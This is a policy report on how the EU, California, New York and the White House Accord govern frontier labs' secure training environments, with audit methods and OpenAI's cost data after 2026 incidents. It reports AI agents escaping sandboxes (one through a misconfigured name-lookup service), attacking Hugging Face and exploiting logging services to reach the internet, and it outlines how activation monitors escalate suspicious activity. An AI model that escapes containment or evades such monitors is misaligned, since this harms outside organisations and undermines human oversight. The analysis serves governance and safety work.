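The lab has to give the AI Office its full safety framework. Before it releases a model in the EU, it also writes a report describing its security measures and how they would stop the attackers it has named. At least once a year after the release, it assesses whether it has followed its framework and records any lapses and the reasons for them. If the framework contains a rule about approved environments, this assessment should cover breaches of that rule. But the lab does the assessment itself, and the Code calls for outside security reviews only "if internal expertise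 is inadequate", so a lab that trusts its own experts could decide that it does not need one.

The Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and recall them since 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Using these powers well takes technical staff. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

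### Plans that labs write for themselves

SB 53 leaves the choice of controls to the lab. According to Kodama and Chen, a large developer's published framework must describe how it prevents insiders and outsiders from changing or transferring unreleased weights without permission. California can then fine the developer for breaking its own commitments. If a lab publishes the sentence "we train frontier models only on approved clusters", it turns an internal rule into a legal duty. If it writes instead that it restricts access "as appropriate", a breach will be much harder to prove.

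California's SB 53 applies once a company has begun training a large enough model, so it can cover a model that is never released. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, while the European maximum of 3% would be $15 million. If a team ran 100 unapproved jobs, the company might owe up to $100 million if a court counted each job as a violation, or only $1 million if it counted them all as one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

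According to Kodama and Chen's summary, California's incident reporting rules count unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A lab could therefore have its most valuable model stolen and have no duty to report the theft under that provision. Under the EU Code, it would have five days to report a serious breach of this kind after learning that its model was involved.

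California also treats it as an incident when a model deceptively subverts its developer's controls, except in tests designed to elicit deception. It is debatable whether OpenAI's July incident would qualify. The agents got around the company's controls during a test of their hacking skills, not deception, but their methods may not have been deceptive. Developers must report such incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

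SB 53 may be most useful for the protection it gives to employees, because an engineer may know about a training run that appears in no log. California protects employees who reasonably believe that their company has broken the law and report it to the authorities. Kodama and Chen give violating a company's published safety policy as an example of such a breach. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for staff who work on risk, and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

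New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and their frameworks will need more detail than California's SB 53 requires. Kodama and Chen describe the two laws as otherwise quite similar, so the RAISE Act also mostly enforces plans that the labs have written.

### How specific the published commitments are

The value of these state laws depends on what the labs' frameworks promise. Stelling and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

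Scores for security measures varied most. Amazon got 74% for almost three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses. Microsoft got 49%. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had described their measures in detail for less capable models but not for the most capable ones, each got 40%. xAI scored 0% because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". An inspector could check whether Amazon uses the encryption it names, but would struggle to show that xAI's standards were not "appropriate".

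Of the 12 companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for outside checks on security, and each scored just 25% on that criterion. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. They also involve judgement, and companies including Google and Anthropic have revised their frameworks since. Still, the study reveals that SB 53 gives companies an incentive to describe their controls vaguely, because precise descriptions give the state more promises to enforce. A vague framework must still cover the topics the law requires. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had already become weaker without a clear explanation.

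### The dispute over models in testing

It is unclear whether the EU Act applies to a model before its release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some legal experts conclude that the Act does not cover models that are still in testing. This argument is strongest for models that a company never meant to release, such as the research prototype in OpenAI's July incident. If the prototype does not meet the definition, the duties in Article 55 never applied to it.

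The case for covering internal work starts with Article 55, which requires companies to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would add little if the Act excluded everything before release. Defenders of the exclusion can reply that it refers to the development of models that reach the market, or to further work on them afterwards. On that reading, a lab would be responsible for how it trained a product, but not for an abandoned experiment.

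The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as being on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not those of models with systemic risk. A lab whose engineers use an unreleased frontier model as a coding assistant might therefore already have duties under the Act. The argument that the Act applies is weaker for a model that runs only in sandboxed evaluations.

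Signatories have also accepted more explicit wording from Samwald and colleagues, who write that companies should manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. This makes it harder for OpenAI or Anthropic to argue that they never expected the Code to affect their research clusters. But the Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, so it cannot extend the Act to models that the Act excludes.

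Punto Informatico reports that a Commission official offered a compromise. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Under this reading, the Commission could not require a lab to test a dangerous model in a secure environment, and could punish the lab only if something escaped. Defenders of the reading would also have to explain how an escape turns an excluded research model into a regulated one. Punto Informatico says this broad interpretation could lead to the first legal battles between the Commission and the companies.

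### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before they told the public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October, after meeting its panel of scientific experts, the AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, according to Punto Informatico. The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

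On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. Its unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions. This theory covers more than the official's compromise because the companies would have breached the Act by preparing poorly, before any model escaped.

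A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The next day, Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* repeated that position and reported no new step. If the Commission opens proceedings, its decision could establish whether the Act gives it any authority over how a lab secures its test environments.

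### The White House Accord

The United States has no comparable federal law. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

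The signatories agreed to monitor their models during training and after release, and to ensure that models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways. A team inside each company checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks again, and both report to an independent committee of the company's board.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement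 in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

All of these commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that none of them sets a deadline for the auditors to finish. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards that the auditor will presumably use. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord does not provide for a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single method of testing. A company that asked its auditor only to review documents could therefore claim to have kept the promise, as could one that asked its auditor to inspect every research cluster.

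Trump's earlier executive order on frontier models is also voluntary. Under it, the government seeks access to companies' most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order does not authorise compulsory licences, and most of the training is already done by the time the government gets access.

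### Four ways to make labs comply

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares stronger and weaker alternatives for the United States. It outlines four models for AI, based on expert interviews and a study of seven American security regimes in industries that included nuclear power, chemicals and health care. In the table, "penetration test" means an authorised attempt to break in.

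| Model | How outsiders check | Main sanctions | Security | Compliance | Burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Audits, inspections in person and government penetration tests | Rising penalties and suspension of operations | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Audits by a third party and regular scans for software flaws | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
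| Certification by industry | Audits by a third party and regular scans for software flaws | Loss of the certificate and public disclosure | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | No formal checks | None | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are RAND's judgements about regimes that do not yet exist. Of the four, government-enforced standards would do the most to make a lab follow a rule about approved environments, because officials could enter a data centre, check it against the lab's security plan and shut down an operation that fell short. This model would need new legislation, and Mitch and colleagues warn that it would probably impose the greatest costs on the industry.

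Authorisation for federal use would work through contracts. The government would buy only from developers that met its security requirements, so a lab with large federal customers would have a strong reason to comply. A lab that did not want the business could ignore the requirements, and very strict terms might persuade more labs to do so. An agency that buys access to a finished model may care most about the servers that run it and the data the agency sends to them. Unless the contract also covered training, a lab could secure those servers and change little about its research cluster.

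Industry certification would let engineers who know the systems write the rules, and companies might take the rules more seriously if they had helped write them. But the founders of the certification scheme would have to keep the requirements mild enough for companies to join. Under the fourth model, the government would share intelligence and offer help with penetration tests and staff vetting, but each lab would decide what to do with the intelligence and help.

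Mitch and colleagues found that a regime works less well if it lacks a capable institution to run it, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, or enforcement. By that measure, all the current arrangements are incomplete. California can impose penalties but lets each lab write its own requirements. The EU Code has detailed requirements but relies heavily on labs to report on themselves. The Accord provides for outside verification but has no common standards or penalties.

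### What an auditor would need to see

If a lab states that it trained its latest model only in approved environments, an outside auditor asked to confirm this has to look for work done elsewhere, not just inspect the approved clusters.

The auditor first needs a list of all the computing power the lab could have used, and should not rely on the lab to provide it. Financial auditors often confirm a client's balances directly with its bank. An AI auditor could similarly ask cloud providers what the lab and its subsidiaries had rented, then compare the answers with the lab's payments, processor deliveries and electricity bills. The list should also include contractors and research partners with access to the lab's models.

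Next, the auditor can estimate how much computing the model required. For a model that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a common approximation is:

training operations = 6 × parameters × pieces of training text

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If each processor sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the run takes about 83 million processor-hours, or 69 days on 50,000 processors. If the lab's job register shows only 55 million processor-hours for the run, the auditor should ask where the rest of the training took place.

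The estimate is rough. If each processor performs 500 trillion operations a second, the same run takes about 67 million processor-hours, so a modest error in the assumed speed could hide 17 million processor-hours of other work. The auditor needs the training logs, which record how fast the processors worked. Even with the logs, this method can reveal a missing run only if it is large.

An auditor may be able to find smaller runs through the history of the weights. The auditor would need the signed build record of every checkpoint that led to the released model, and should question any checkpoint that lacks one. The registry that the EU Code requires would help, as would logs of every transfer into and out of protected storage. The auditor could also pick experimental results from internal presentations and ask to see the jobs that produced them.

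Finally, the auditor should be able to interview engineers without their managers present, since some runs leave no trace in company records. The auditor's independence also matters, because under the Accord each company hires its own auditor. The EU Code offers some protection by letting outside security reviewers decide whether to publish their findings.

With all this evidence, an auditor could reasonably report no sign of a large unrecorded training run, but nobody could certify that no employee had ever tested an idea on a rented machine. A lab that wants a firmer result could ask the auditor to test a narrower claim, for example that every checkpoint in the released model's history came from an approved cluster.

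## What the controls cost in speed, compute and openness

Most public evidence about the drawbacks of stricter development environments comes from OpenAI, which tightened its rules in the summer of 2026 while it was training new models. It has published dates, some measurements of its processor use and an estimate of the cost of monitoring. It has said much less about how the rules affect daily research.

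### Two pauses and a held training run

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service that its training jobs used to run code, then restored it with heavy restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the compute used for RL training fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. In the following weeks, the company also paused RL training for two weeks on its newest models meant for release and put its largest planned RL run on hold. Meanwhile, it ran smaller jobs to test its safeguards and gather evidence about how the models behaved.

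Many jobs stayed paused after the two weeks because engineers still had to move them into environments that met the new standard. Forkast reports that Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of safety and alignment research, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". The largest run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI had moved staff onto security, safety and alignment, and described "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

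A second pause began on 20 September, after a model escaped its offline environment through a misconfigured name-lookup service. According to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), frontier RL training and inference resumed on 1 October, 11 days later. The two pauses total about 25 days in a little over ten weeks, although they did not cover exactly the same work.

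The statement refers to frontier RL training in general, so it does not show whether the run that was on hold in August has started. That run is unlikely to be the one behind GPT-6 Astra, because it was still on hold on 26 August and OpenAI released Astra eight days later, on 3 September. Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run to date, on more than 100,000 processors in Texas.

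Delays have continued since training resumed. In November OpenAI said it had held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It also said that safety cases and its demand for stronger evidence of good behaviour were slowing releases.

### What happened to the idle processors

On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and restricted the model to more secure environments. Over the next week, the processor time allocated to RL work on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

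These figures imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the allocation before the restriction, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that researchers moved some training and experiments to other models, which matches what staff told the company informally. Because the processors stayed busy, the main drawback that week was the delay to Astra research, which a count of idle machines would not have shown.

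OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, despite the restrictions. This does not show that the controls were harmless, because the company's computing power had grown considerably since 2025 and researchers were using coding agents more. The measure also ignores the size of experiments, and a lab may learn less from ten small ones than from one large run it had to postpone.

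### The price of monitoring

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitors. The effect on a whole training run depends on how much of the run is monitored inference:

added compute = monitored share × monitoring overhead

If 60% of an RL run's compute is monitored inference, and monitoring adds 20% to the compute for that inference, the whole run needs 12% more compute. A run of 100 million processor-hours would then need 112 million. On the same number of processors, a 30-day run would take about 33.6 days.

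The 60% is only an example. The share is high when a model makes many long attempts at each task, and close to zero in pretraining, which involves very little inference. OpenAI also says the overhead varies substantially between jobs.

| Monitored inference as a share of the run | Added compute at 10% overhead | At 20% overhead | At 30% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| 60% | 6% | 12% | 18% |
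| 90% | 9% | 18% | 27% |

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the overhead as a fifth of a computing cluster spent on policing models. That is too high. In the example, monitoring takes 12 million of the 112 million processor-hours, or just under 11%.

The overhead depends partly on how much activity the detectors pass on for investigation. These small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a piece of text), and send anything suspicious to automated investigators that use much more computing power. Suppose the detectors add 2%, and an investigation takes three times as much compute as the model used to produce the activity under review. If the detectors pass on 6% of the activity, the total overhead is 2% + 3 × 6%, or 20%. If they pass on 12%, it is 38%. Overhead would therefore be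 higher for a model that often probes its limits, or with detectors that raise many false alarms.

*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not plan to bill customers for the monitoring. The company therefore has to accept lower margins or cut back on other work.

### Costs that fall once and costs that recur

Rebuilding the container service, moving jobs into new environments and creating the first offline copy of the web are mostly one-time tasks. Monitoring recurs with every run it covers, and access reviews, safety cases and updates to the saved web pages also recur.

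Attack tests are also a recurring use of compute. Before training resumed in October, OpenAI used hundreds of billions of tokens to have its own models search for ways out of the research environment, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. The company has since reserved substantial computing power to run these tests continuously, and it uses the results to help decide whether training can go ahead.

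A lab that builds its environment for its current model may have to migrate the same jobs again for the next one. OpenAI restricted its research environment on 20 July, then had to impose stricter requirements on Astra 18 days later. Building to a higher standard at the start takes more work but could avoid some of these migrations.

Monitoring grows with the amount of inference, so a small lab needs less of it. But an offline web or a secure container service takes about as much engineering work for 50 researchers as for 5,000, which means more work per researcher at a small lab.

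### Effects on daily research

Isolation can slow debugging because engineers need information from a run to find out why it failed. After July, OpenAI cut many of its research environment's outside connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company's test agents found flaws in almost all of these services, and that the flaws gave them limited internet access. OpenAI patched the flaws and tightened the network restrictions. Cutting every connection would have removed the risk, but an engineer called about a failing run at night might have had to drive to a secure site to read its logs.

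Models in training can also now use browsers and other software only offline, with saved pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", so some tests may still need it. It is not yet known how well a model trained on saved pages will handle live websites, where prices change, forms fail and other people respond.

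Restrictions on AI agents may now slow staff more than restrictions on people would. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Agents help with debugging in particular. Several teams held office hours for researchers with failing experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. If a lab limited what agents could read or run, researchers might have to bring those problems back to colleagues who are no longer set up to handle them. This is conjecture, since OpenAI's figures measure how much staff use agents, not what happens when staff lose access to them.

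The effect on sharing between teams is also largely conjecture. Compartments would hide other teams' work from a researcher, so she might spend two weeks repeating an experiment that had already failed. An agent with access only to her compartment could not warn her. Labs will find this duplication hard to measure, partly because she would never know about it.

Staff and former staff have described the difficulty but not quantified it. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, quoted in UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, wrote that training runs need many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers constantly create, change and test environments. The engineer still considers secure sandboxes a tractable problem, according to Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

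Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, is more doubtful about full air gaps. He told Fortune that research teams would essentially have to live beside data centres in places like Iowa, and that he was not sure the security benefit justified the overhead. A lab that trains at several sites would have to split its teams between them or keep sending people back and forth. Adler's view is an informed judgement, but Anthropic's trials of isolated research environments could provide a measurement if the company publishes the results.

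### Whether strict rules encourage workarounds

Researchers with deadlines may avoid a slow process. They can copy data to a more convenient machine, describe a job as less sensitive than it is, or ask for an exception and keep renewing it. A strict rule could then leave the lab with less control than a milder one, because work would move to places that nobody monitors.

The August figures offer some indirect support for this. When OpenAI restricted Astra, researchers soon found other uses for the processors. They broke no rule, and OpenAI presents the shift as a natural result of having valuable computing power available. But it shows how quickly people adapt to a restriction, and a lab should expect some to adapt in ways it has not approved.

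Defenders of strict rules reply that the lab should make the approved path the easiest one. This is hard because there are so many requests. If 2,000 researchers each change an environment once a week and every change needs ten minutes of human review, the lab needs about eight full-time reviewers. If each review takes an hour, it needs 50, and a queue will form whenever several of them are away. Automatic checks for routine changes would let reviewers focus on the risky ones. Saved web pages and a well-stocked package mirror would reduce the number of requests.

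Convenience can also weaken security, as OpenAI's shared package service did in July. It is safer to make approved work easier by supplying more material inside the boundary and deciding requests quickly than by adding connections to the outside. Some teams will still need a live service that a copy can't replace, and the approved path will remain slower for them.

### When one lab pays and others do not

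A lab that adopts these controls alone may fall behind rivals that don't. Constantin reports that in August, while OpenAI had its largest run on hold, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Adler's doubts about air gaps also concerned the "tax" on a company that adopted them unilaterally. If the careful lab loses its lead, the most capable models may end up with a developer that protects them less well, and the public would gain little from the careful lab's controls.

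Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* says that some safeguards are worth much less to society unless other labs adopt them too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for the industry to coordinate on "shared safety standards". ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) notes that OpenAI nevertheless acted on its own.

The competitive argument is strongest for controls that mostly benefit outsiders, such as a long delay in releasing a dangerous capability that a rival is about to release. It is weaker for controls that protect the lab itself. Better protection for weights, for example, keeps a competitor from getting an expensive model for nothing, whatever other labs do. Containment can also save time by preventing pauses. In the earlier example, the 12% overhead from monitoring would take about 117 days of training to add up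 to one two-week pause. If monitoring prevented one such pause in three months, the lab would save about three days overall.

Poor containment has other consequences. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Each had to find out what the agents had done on its systems, and some may become more reluctant to do business with OpenAI.

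OpenAI's delays have not stopped it from releasing new models so far. It released GPT-6 Astra, at first to a limited set of organisations, about two weeks after announcing that its largest run was on hold. This is weak evidence about the restrictions' long-term effect, because most of Astra's training must have taken place before they began. A lead lost in August might not show until the following year's models.

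Some of what a lab spends on security also benefits its rivals. According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI's test agents found flaws in the Linux kernel, gVisor and other open-source projects, and OpenAI sent those projects fixes. Any lab that uses this software can install the fixes without paying for the search. This makes OpenAI's spending more valuable to the public, but it also gives other labs a reason to leave the search to someone else.

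### Secrecy and safety research

Safety researchers often need the access that security staff want to restrict. To study why a model cheats, they may need its weights, its training data and records of its attempts. If they have to wait months for a secure environment while product teams keep working elsewhere, the controls could make models harder to steal but leave their behaviour less well understood.

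OpenAI responded by moving safety and alignment jobs into the new environments first. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the processor time for Astra-class RL experiments went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements, which is consistent with that priority. Moving these jobs first does not remove the delay, though, and people can disagree about which research counts as safety work. For example, an experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better product, so its team can argue for moving it early.

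The priority also helps only people who already have access. METR and Redwood Research are outside organisations, so they depend on the lab to let them in. Their access mattered after the July incident, when their investigation reached a different conclusion from OpenAI's first account of why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to NDTV, they also reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in October. Those findings would have been just as useful to an attacker, so there is good reason to vet outside researchers and give the lab time to fix flaws before publication. But a lab that excluded outsiders altogether would have to find such flaws itself.

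Labs can disclose some effects of their controls with little risk. OpenAI's figures on Astra's processor allocation showed outsiders how a restriction had affected research, but a thief could learn almost nothing from them about how to get in. Labs can also publish the average wait for an approval or the number of jobs still paused with little risk. Records of a model's attempts are harder to release because they can contain working attacks, private data or unpublished training methods. Researchers who need these records may therefore have to work inside the lab's approved environment.
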